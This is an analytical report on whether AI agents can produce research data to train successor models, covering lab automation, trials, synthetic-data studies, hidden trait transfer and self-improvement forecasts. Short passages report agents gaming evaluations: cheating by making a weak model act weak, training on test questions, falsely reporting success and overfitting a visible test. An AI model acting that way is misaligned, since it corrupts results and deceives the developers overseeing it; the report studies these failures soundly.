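|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 days | 30 years |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 2.6 days | 9 years |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 1.8 days | 6 years |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 21 hours | 3 years |

A laboratory that can afford six times as many tests can finish in a fifth of the time. This is worthwhile when a test costs 3 cents, but not when it costs $100 million. It also works only if the researchers know what they are looking for, because a result that leads to an unanticipated question requires another round of tests.

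Agents can also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well. Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent a set of chemical reactions that a laboratory had already measured, and revealed results only when the agent asked for them. The agent found the best reaction on about its seventh try, compared with an average of 14.5 tries in random order. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, report that agents studying how to grow thin films of a common battery material in a University of Tokyo laboratory found a narrow range of good temperatures, from 650°C to 690°C, in 18 experiments.

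Robots also speed up the work. RoboChem, an automated chemistry system, can find good conditions for making 10 to 20 molecules in a week, which *Materials Informatics* (2026) says would take a student several months. Lila's Beam told Scientific American that intelligence limits most Nobel-level discoveries more than the number of experiments does. He may be right about some fields, but even a very good hypothesis still has to be tested at least once.

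Failed experiments also produce useful data, though journals seldom report them. In the A-Lab's battery project, 71 of the agents' last 75 samples missed the target, but each still had an X-ray pattern and a measured conductivity. By comparing weak conductors with good ones, Fei and colleagues found that removing lithium improves conductivity up to a point and then reduces it.

### Public laboratories

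Governments are starting to pay for such laboratories. The largest effort is probably the Genesis Mission, a US programme to connect AI models with the Department of Energy's laboratories and data. Scientific American reports that it is backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. In December 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as part of the programme. The US National Science Foundation has separately committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories, according to Google DeepMind.

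Canada's Acceleration Consortium started before the Genesis Mission. Its *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 automated laboratories at the University of Toronto and more than 100 researchers around the world, but describes the consortium as still in its "build phase" after three years of a seven-year grant. The Genesis Mission could easily take as long to produce much data.

These sums aren't large by private standards, since Periodic alone raised $300 million at its launch. But public laboratories could be especially useful sources of training data if they share their results. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures, and a company has little reason to give its rivals anything similar. Government agencies can also set common standards for instruments and data, which would reduce the need for custom adapters.

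Google DeepMind uses both. It has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays independent scientists to test ideas they develop with its Co-Scientist system.

Public officials also have fairly modest expectations. Michael Witherell, who directs the national laboratory that runs the A-Lab with the University of California, told Scientific American that the job is to show that AI can double the pace of science. The magazine reports a hundredfold speedup for the A-Lab, but the two figures could both be right because making samples is only part of science.

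### What robots can't speed up

In the protein project, most of the delay came from the work around the experiment. In other experiments, most of it comes from what the researchers are waiting to observe:

| Experiment | What automation can shorten | What it can't shorten much |
|---|---|---|
| A battery salt at the A-Lab | 76 minutes of handling | 21 hours of heating |
| One round of protein mixtures at Ginkgo | Several weeks of preparation, repairs and analysis | 20 hours of reaction |
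| Lila's treatment in monkeys | Design and preparation | 14 days of blood tests |
| A large trial of a heart drug | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis | Years of waiting to see who has a heart attack |

Even the times in the last column can sometimes be shortened. A chemist might find a recipe that needs less heating, for instance. But observing the effects of taking a drug for five years takes at least five years.

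### Clinical trials

A drug that works in animals normally has to pass three phases of trials in people. These are rough averages from before the recent wave of AI, and individual drugs vary a lot:

| Stage | Main question | People | Typical length | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Tens | 2 years | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 3 to 4 years | $60 million |
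| Phase 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | Hundreds to thousands | 3 years | $250 million |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 1 year | Small by comparison |

The whole process takes about ten years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter it fail. A developer who wanted data on whether new drugs work in people would therefore wait years for each result, and most of them would be negative.

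So far, AI has most clearly saved time in the work before clinical trials. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a candidate cancer drug 25% faster. If finding a candidate normally takes four years, this saves one of the about 14 years from the start of the project to approval. Lila's treatment has also not yet reached trials, which are the slow part. Matt Gardner, who follows the industry for the property firm CBRE, told Scientific American that there is hope for faster and cheaper drug discovery but that "we're not there yet".

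AI could also shorten parts of a trial. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and recruits 20 a month. Recruitment takes 30 months, the last patient must then be observed for 24 months, and the analysis takes six months, for a total of 60 months. If AI doubled the speed of recruitment and cut the analysis to one month, the trial would take 40 months. A more capable AI would help very little beyond that, because the 24 months of observation would remain.

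Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign of success, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs after heart attacks because they prevented irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo. A model trained only on heartbeat recordings would have rated these drugs as effective.

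The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine is the best counterexample to all this. Its main trial began in July 2020 and had shown by November that the vaccine worked. The companies recruited more than 40,000 people and ran stages of development in parallel that are normally done in sequence. The disease was also spreading fast, so enough people in the placebo group caught it within a few months. Money and urgency could shorten many other trials, and so could AI if it took over some of the organising. But a trial of a vaccine against a rare infection would need far more people or far more time, and a trial of a drug to slow dementia has to last long enough for the disease to progress in patients who don't get the drug.

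Choosing better drugs to test may help more than running faster trials. If AI raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, even if each trial took just as long. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, which works on gene editing, favours this approach. Its director, Brad Ringeisen, wants more precise models of disease and worries that researchers will train AI on existing data because collecting better data costs more.

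### Experiments on an economy

Economists often can't run an experiment. To learn how a higher minimum wage affects jobs, they would ideally raise it in randomly chosen places, but few governments would agree. They usually look for a natural experiment instead, in which something other than the researcher changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one.

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the change and again some eight months later. Average employment per restaurant rose by 0.6 full-time jobs in New Jersey and fell by 2.2 in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed the same trend, the estimated effect of the higher wage is:

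0.6 − (−2.2) = 2.8 extra jobs per restaurant

Other economists disputed the data and the choice of Pennsylvania as a comparison. An AI agent could do the interviews in a day and the arithmetic in a second, but it would still have to wait for a state to raise its minimum wage, and then another eight months for restaurants to adjust.

Some economic questions do allow real experiments. In the 1990s, the US government offered vouchers by lottery to families in public housing for moving to less poor neighbourhoods. Early studies found little effect on the parents' earnings. In 2015, Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found that people who had moved as young children earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar people whose families got no voucher. Nobody could have measured this effect much earlier, however good their software, because the children had to grow up first.

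In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying a basic income to people in some villages for 12 years to see how a long-term guarantee affects them. The payments began around 2018, so the full results can't arrive before about 2030. Adding more villages would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't produce the full results any sooner.

Online businesses are a major exception to the slow pace of economic experiments. A shop can randomly show customers one of two prices and measure the effect on sales within days, and an AI agent could run thousands of such tests a year. This would produce a lot of causal data about short-term buying, but less about whether customers come to resent the shop. Some of the largest economic questions can't be tested in parallel, because a country can't try ten interest rates at once.

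Agents could also work through old records much faster than economists have. Governments have changed thousands of taxes, wages and benefits, and nobody has studied most of those changes carefully. Studying them could quickly produce many useful findings, but the number of past changes is limited, and many have no good comparison group. Agents will still have to wait for a country to try a new policy before they can measure how people respond to it.

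## What training on AI-made research data does to the next model

Even if agents produce good research data, the next model may not learn much from it. This step has the least direct evidence. No developer seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train one copy of a large model on records of AI-run research and another on the same amount of ordinary data, then compare how well the two do research. The published studies used small models, mostly with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and in most of them a stronger model made the data for a weaker one, which isn't possible for a company that already has the strongest model.

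### Turning papers into exercises

One of the most careful studies comes from Meta, where Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, had agents turn computer science papers into exam questions. The process goes like this:

1. An agent reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme.
2. Another agent rejects the question if, for example, the background text gives away the answer.
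3. A weak model with 4 billion parameters tries the question three times, and a judge marks its answers.
4. If the weak model averages below 50%, a strong model with 397 billion parameters also tries three times.
5. The system accepts the question if the strong model averages at least 65% and leads by at least 20 points. Otherwise the agent gets feedback on what went wrong and writes a new question from another angle.

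An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy. First attempts usually asked for a broad summary of the paper, while later ones asked about particular steps in an algorithm. More than 10,000 papers gave 2,800 accepted questions, and 1,300 of those passed a final quality check.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the weak model on these questions. For comparison, they trained another copy on ordinary synthetic questions, which a model had written in one go. They repeated the comparison in law and in mathematics and physics:

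| Test | Before training | Ordinary synthetic data | Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary synthetic questions | 63.0% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Computer science, Autodata questions | 36.6% | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Law, a separate benchmark | 28.0% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics and physics, a separate benchmark | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

The computer science results are the least convincing because the same systems wrote the test questions, and one model scored both the training and the tests. The law result is much better evidence because the benchmark came from elsewhere, a second judge agreed with the first, and the trained model beat the strong model, which scored 40.4%.

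In law, the ordinary questions were too hard for the weak model. It often scored zero on every attempt, which leaves no signal for reinforcement learning, so the agents made the questions easier. Most of Autodata's benefit therefore seems to come from matching the questions' difficulty to the model. In mathematics and physics, the benefit over ordinary synthetic data was only 0.4 points. About half of the improvement there came from shorter reasoning, since the model ran out of space on 4% of problems instead of 24%.

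These agents did no research of their own, because the knowledge came from papers that people had written. They also needed a model about 100 times the size of the one they were training. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that one model could fill both roles if the strong version had more computing time or extra information. A leading developer would need that single-model setup, but the experiments used two different models.

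An earlier post on Meta's *Autodata* project reports that some agents cheated by telling the weak model to act weak. It also reports that some questions depended too much on exact figures from a single paper. A successor could learn to answer those questions without getting better at reasoning.

### Practice on invented research projects

A Microsoft project went further and gave models practice at running experiments. Cai and Behl's *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 invented machine-learning projects. For each topic, GPT-5 looked for a real dataset, then wrote a starting program and a way to score improvements. Of 1,000 topics, 555 became tasks that ran properly.

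GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times. The researchers kept about 17,000 of the 34,000 resulting traces, favouring those that beat the starting program, and trained smaller models to imitate them. On MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, scores rose by 9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 12% for one with 8 billion.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, a later and fuller version of the work, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) averaged three rounds of testing and found gains of 5.7% and 9.1% for the same two sizes, and 5.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters. On a second benchmark, with different code and goals, the largest model improved from 0.13 to 0.42, though results varied a lot between rounds. Much of what the models learned was good working habits. They had often got stuck repeating a useless edit, but after training they usually tried something else.

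GPT-5 never beat the starting program on 195 of the 555 tasks, so those tasks contributed no successful traces, and the students were learning to do what GPT-5 could already do. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a much weaker teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the students, the gains fell to about 3%, and one student did worse in one of its three rounds. The weaker teacher also produced far fewer usable traces, so part of the drop may come from having less data, but this setup is closer to a model training its equal.

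### How close agents come to human teams

PostTrainBench measures how well agents can do post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training to turn it into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, an agent gets a small pre-trained model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test without human help. There are four models and seven tests. The standard to beat is the finished version of each model that its developer released.

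The original paper, *PostTrainBench* (2026), gave the best agent in March a score of 23.2%. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list newer scores from November:

| Who did the post-training | Average score | Share of the human teams' improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 0% |
| Best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 46% |
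| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | 66% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% | 100% |

The best agents in the table went from about a third of the improvement humans achieved to about two thirds in eight months. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek themselves, on a slower chip but with useful datasets already downloaded.

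The comparison with people is also uneven. The human teams had far more than the agents' ten hours, but they were building assistants that could do many things, while an agent only had to raise one score. Some agents also had help from a larger model. DeepSeek used one as a teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, which the rules allow. Agents in the original study sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own.

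### Training a model to train models

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a model gets better at this work by learning from other agents' records of it. They converted datasets from published papers into 281 practice tasks and collected traces from frontier models. They threw out traces that showed bad habits or cheating, or that ended without a better model, which left only 324.

Training on these raised a 35-billion-parameter model's PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, above GPT-5.5's score in the same set-up, and a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 7.7% to 16.5%. This is probably the best evidence for the argument's last premise, that a successor trained on research data does better research.

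The larger student may even have outperformed its teachers, the models that produced the traces. Gao and colleagues say those models were weaker than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that scored 29.5%. A student can outperform its teachers because it learns only from their best work. The filtering seems to have mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of the benchmark, scored on a different scale, the student reached 26 when the researchers filtered traces only by result, 31 when they filtered only by behaviour, and 53 when they used both filters.

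But filtering also removes examples of the hardest tasks. The teachers rarely managed to improve a model on difficult mathematics, so few traces of that work passed the filter, and the student remained weak there. The researchers also did not have the student train its own successor.

### Choosing data instead of making it

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested only a smaller job, choosing what to train on. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol picked 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Everything else about the training stayed fixed, so any difference in results came from the agents' choices.

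With the best selection of mathematics data, the model averaged 65.6% on four tests that the agents never saw, versus 59.7% with a random selection. On one of those tests, the 2025 AIME competition, it solved 14 of the 30 problems at least once in 32 tries, compared with 10 with the random selection. In the other three tasks (code selection, reward design and the order of training problems), the average gains on unseen tests were about two to three points. All of these figures are the best of three runs.

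The agents could see their score on one test, while the researchers tracked their score on a second, hidden test. Late in the search for better mathematics data, the visible score rose from 47.8% to 54.4% while the hidden one fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. The fall amounts to fewer than two problems, so it could partly be noise. But we would also expect this pattern if the agents had started to find data that suited the visible test and little else. A developer running a closed loop would need fresh hidden tests to notice this, and would have to keep the results from the agents.

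Ding and colleagues also report that agents working on one direction at a time spent 57% to 69% of their time running or waiting for experiments. Thinking took less than half the time, even though the research needed only a computer.

### Models that set their own tasks

A model can also write its own exercises. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) among the main examples. In that system, a model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. The same model then tries to solve puzzles made from the program, input and output, such as predicting the output, working out a possible input, or reconstructing the program from examples.

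The model also gets a reward for writing good puzzles. If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, the reward for writing it is:

1 − *s*, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for writing a puzzle that is solved in one of every eight attempts, and nothing for one that is impossible or trivial, so it keeps writing puzzles near the limit of its ability. This meets Silver and Sutton's condition that the data should improve as the agent does.

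Zhao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from human text and code, and trained it further without any more human-made tasks. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Larger models gained more.

Running a program in Python almost always gives the correct output. *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), uses a weaker verifier. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another copy answers each several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. About 79% of those answers were correct in the first round, but only 63% were by the third, as the questions got harder. The model still improved over the three rounds.

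Meta's *SPICE* is one response to this problem. It has a model write questions from documents that the solver can't see, so the answers come from outside the model. But the documents are human text, which was the resource running short.

### Whether the gains spread and last

Goel predicts that practice at research will make a model better at planning and reasoning in general. Absolute Zero gives this some support, because practice on programs raised mathematics scores by 15 points. Zhao and colleagues compared this with coding models trained on human-written tasks, which improved by less than one point in mathematics. But mathematics and programming both reward careful step-by-step logic, so the skill only had to transfer between fairly similar fields.

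In other studies, models have mostly improved on tasks similar to their training data. Gao and colleagues' student model did best on tests that resembled its practice tasks. It was weaker on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat. Large improvements on that test usually depend on a stronger teacher, and the student's training traces contained no open-ended chat. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses a design that fits Goel's prediction better, with 242 practice tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. But each task is to reproduce a figure on a computer within an hour, so success wouldn't show that the model could plan months of laboratory work.

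There is even less evidence about repeated rounds. AlphaProof kept improving over a long training run, with a perfect checker. The Microsoft and RSI-Dojo students each went through one round. In a survey published in September, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. They also conclude that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

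Some of the gains also look like one-time gains. Models in the Microsoft project stopped repeating useless edits, and Autodata's student stopped running out of space. In RSI-Dojo, early improvements typically came from fixing formats and getting the small model to end its replies. A second round can't fix these problems again, so smaller gains after a large first one would be unsurprising, unless the later data contained something harder to learn.

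### What developers have disclosed

No frontier developer has publicly reported how much of a model's training data came from AI agents doing research. Weston and Foerster describe synthetic data as a standard building block of frontier models but don't say what share of the training data it makes up. The trillions of synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon and Trinity are mostly rephrased web pages and solved exercises, not data from AI agents doing research.

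The closest thing to a disclosure is about how the training was run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI said that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings, select chips and run the post-training script for Luna. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. Even the original claim was about a large model working on a smaller one, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much of Luna's data was made by agents.

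### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit faults that nobody would find by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

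Students can pick up more worrying traits in the same way. Another teacher had learned to write insecure code, which had also made it malicious in ordinary conversation. The researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the filtered lists still gave malicious answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, which are much closer to research traces than lists of numbers are, also passed on the trait, even when the researchers kept only correct solutions.

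The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same model, or nearly the same one. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change *a*, and one small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters by *b*. Then:

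*a* · *b* ≥ 0

The student can't move away from the teacher and normally moves towards it, whatever the training data is about. The result doesn't apply if the two models started from different parameters.

A later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect depends on a small number of tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary text instead of numbers and passed traits between different models, even after another model had paraphrased every example. Ordinary text can probably carry faint hints of a trait that numbers can't.

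Training a successor from scratch gives it new starting parameters, which should remove most of the risk from data like the number lists. The risk is greater when a developer keeps improving the same model with its own traces, as in most of the loops above. Filtering the data may not help, so it makes sense to test the teacher for bad traits before using anything it writes.

### Mistakes that get past the checks

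Keeping only the research traces that score well can increase the share of flawed ones in the training data. Suppose agents produce 1,000 traces and cheat in 50 of them. All 50 cheats get a good score, but only 190 of the 950 honest attempts do. A developer who keeps every trace with a good score has 240, and the share that shows cheating rises from 5% to 21%. A second check that catches four fifths of the cheats would only bring the share back to 5%. This is a serious concern for AI research in particular, because the agents in InnovationEval reported success for methods that didn't work.

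The best-known calculation of how errors build up comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, imagines a technique that is 99.9% accurate and passes through many generations of AI systems:

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Clark was writing about alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend), but the same arithmetic could apply to training data. It assumes that each generation introduces errors into 0.1% of what is still correct, independently of earlier errors, and that nobody corrects them.

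Correction changes the result a great deal. If each generation also fixes 10% of the errors it inherits, accuracy settles at:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 99%

The error rate then stays at that level in later generations. If only 1% of inherited errors were fixed, it would settle at about 91%. New measurements and proof checkers can both correct inherited errors, so the calculation is much less alarming for mathematics than for fields where a model grades its own output.

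Errors can accumulate much faster than in Clark's example if they aren't independent. In the case that worried Pope and his colleagues, a biased model selects biased data, which makes the next model more biased. If an error rate of 0.1% doubled with every generation, more than half of the output would be wrong after nine generations. At two generations a year, that would take four and a half years, while Clark's 50 generations would take 25.

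## What the answer means for forecasts of AI progress

If AI systems can make good training data for their successors, AI could improve faster than forecasts based on chips and money suggest. Otherwise, progress could slow even as companies build more data centres. Few forecasters model this directly. They usually treat data as a limit, assume computing power can produce it, or leave it out.

### Where data enters a forecast

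Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats human text as a limit that developers can get past by using computing power to have models attempt problems whose answers can be checked. In a piece on how much computing power GPT-6 would need, Epoch AI points out that this blurs the meaning of "training compute", because a large model may have written the data for a smaller one. The same piece lists shortages of text and environments as possible limits on larger training runs.

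Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, leave data out of their main calculation. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, and they ask how AI might develop from human-level systems (AGI) to systems more capable than large organisations of people (ASI). They multiply the yearly growth from cheaper chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. They write that a shortage of good data "may be overcome relatively smoothly" if models train on records of their own actions in simulations and the real world. But they say that even very fast digital researchers have to wait for experiments. If much of the data has to come from the real world, the shortage may be harder to overcome.

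The factor of 3 for better algorithms probably includes a lot of progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Switching to the newest data helped as much as having 12 times the computing power, while switching to the newest recipe helped as much as having 3.7 times. Multiplied together, the two gains come to 44-fold, and data accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

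These gains came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which developers can't keep doing forever. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. They say that if it helps only a little, the main driver of pre-training progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many improvements of this kind by training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results. Agents could therefore speed up improvements in training data without discovering anything about the world.

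### The software-only argument

Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress could keep speeding up without any new chips. Once AI systems do AI research, every improvement in software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which find the next improvement sooner.

People who expect a software-only intelligence explosion usually count synthetic data as software. That is reasonable for proofs and programs, which take only computing power to make and check. But if an AI system's successor also needs measurements of new alloys or patients, the explosion is no longer software-only, because someone has to build laboratories and wait for the results.

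Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a different objection, that some improvements help only in large training runs. Some past software progress therefore depended on ever larger computers, which a software-only explosion wouldn't have. In one invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale would slow the explosion only slightly.

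Data that helps small models may not help large ones. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. The K2 Team's synthetic mathematics data also helped small models quickly and then stopped helping. Agents that test data on small models to save computing power could easily choose data that does little for a large successor.

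### When gains grow and when they fade

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a general model of the whole cycle. It has four main quantities:

- *a* is the gain, meaning how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release, and so reaches the successor.
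- σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves.
- τ is the delay before an improvement comes back as better research.

Three of these combine into a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ

If *R* is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from cycle to cycle and progress speeds up. If it is below 1, they fade. Suppose *a* is 3, σ is 2 and half of each gain reaches the successor. *R* is then 0.75, and after five cycles the effect of an improvement has shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. If the developer finds a way to pass on 80% of each gain, *R* rises to 1.2, and after five cycles the effect is 2.5 times its original size. (This treats the cycles as separate steps, whereas Burtsev's equations are continuous.)

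Most of the uncertainty about research data concerns χ. A result, however good, counts toward χ only if it gets into the successor's training and teaches the successor something. People can take part in the cycle without lowering χ much if they check results quickly enough. Data also affects σ, because new useful data takes more work to produce once agents have answered the well-known open problems and models can solve all their practice tasks.

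In the simplest version of the model, more chips or more money make AI improve faster but leave *R* unchanged. So rapid progress isn't evidence that *R* is above 1. The lack of a noticeable speed-up isn't evidence that *R* is below 1 either, because the speed-up is very slight just after *R* passes 1.

The delay τ doesn't affect whether gains grow, but it limits how fast they can. However quickly the researchers work, the effect of an improvement can't double in less than:

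τ × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*

When *R* is 2, the effect could double once per delay. With Burtsev's assumed delay of six months, it could double twice a year. If every improvement had to wait for a three-year clinical trial, it could double only once every three years.

Burtsev ran the model with several values of the gain. The values of *R* here follow from the paper's formula:

| Gain (*a*) | Highest *R* | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
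|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The table's figures aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, Burtsev placed AGI and ASI at arbitrary points on the scale, and the 24 years in the top row come from surveys of experts. The table does show that feedback can matter a great deal without running away. In the second row, *R* stays far below 1, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. In every row, *R* eventually falls again as the current approach to AI runs out of easy improvements, though a new approach could raise it once more.

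Gains can also grow across an industry even if they would fade inside any one company. Suppose an improvement at either of two developers leads to a follow-on gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Each company's own *R* is 0.7, but the industry's is 1.1. Public archives of research data would increase this spillover, and secrecy would reduce it.

### A fifth of the cycle

Burtsev's model has one delay for everything, but a proof and a drug trial take very different amounts of time. Suppose that making the successor's data takes 50 weeks, including ten weeks of waiting for physical experiments. AI then makes everything else ten times faster. The other 40 weeks shrink to four, so the cycle takes 14 weeks:

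1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast

If AI did the rest of the work instantly, the cycle would still take ten weeks, so it can never run more than five times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much of the original cycle is waiting:

| Share spent waiting | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | None |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
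| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If a successor needs no physical data, the 50 weeks become five. But computer work involves waiting too. The agents that chose training data for Ding and colleagues spent about 60% of their time running experiments or waiting for them. If AI couldn't shorten those runs, making everything else ten times faster would speed up the cycle only 1.6 times. More chips or smaller test models can shorten many computer experiments, but little can shorten a five-year study of a heart drug.

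The calculation also assumes that the successor has to wait for the slow results. A developer could instead train it on the results already available and leave the rest for a later model. Several generations of models might then learn from proofs and programs during a single drug trial. They would improve quickly at mathematics and programming, but learn which new drugs work only as fast as trials produced results. The size of this gap would depend on how well skills carry over between fields, since a model that had become a better scientist by practising on computers could choose better trials to run.

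### Forecasts with dates

The earliest dates are for AI research itself, which needs no physical experiments. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will do AI research without people by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a simple model by Thomas Kwa that gives a later date (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems). The surveys that Burtsev used give much later ones:

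| Who | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Clark | AI research without people | End of 2028 (60% or more) |
| Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (50%) |
| Panel of 205 experts | AGI | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |

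The later dates are mostly for harder milestones, so the rows conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in sounding confident, and a company can set a target without predicting that it will meet it.

The middle claim, that AI can make the data alone wherever a computer can check the results, would be enough to support the forecasts about AI research. Slow laboratory work would hardly affect those forecasts, but it would matter much more for later developments, such as whether an automated AI researcher soon leads to systems that are equally good at medicine.

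In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts the early dates for a different reason. Many forecasters extrapolate the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam compared one popular extrapolation with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the extrapolation implied that a model could handle a week's work, OpenAI's figure would be a little over an hour. Real research is messier than a benchmark, which is consistent with the agents' poor results in InnovationEval.

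### The fall in pre-training loss

The newest evidence that progress is speeding up comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity and measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 (about 0.12) than in the three years before (about 0.07).

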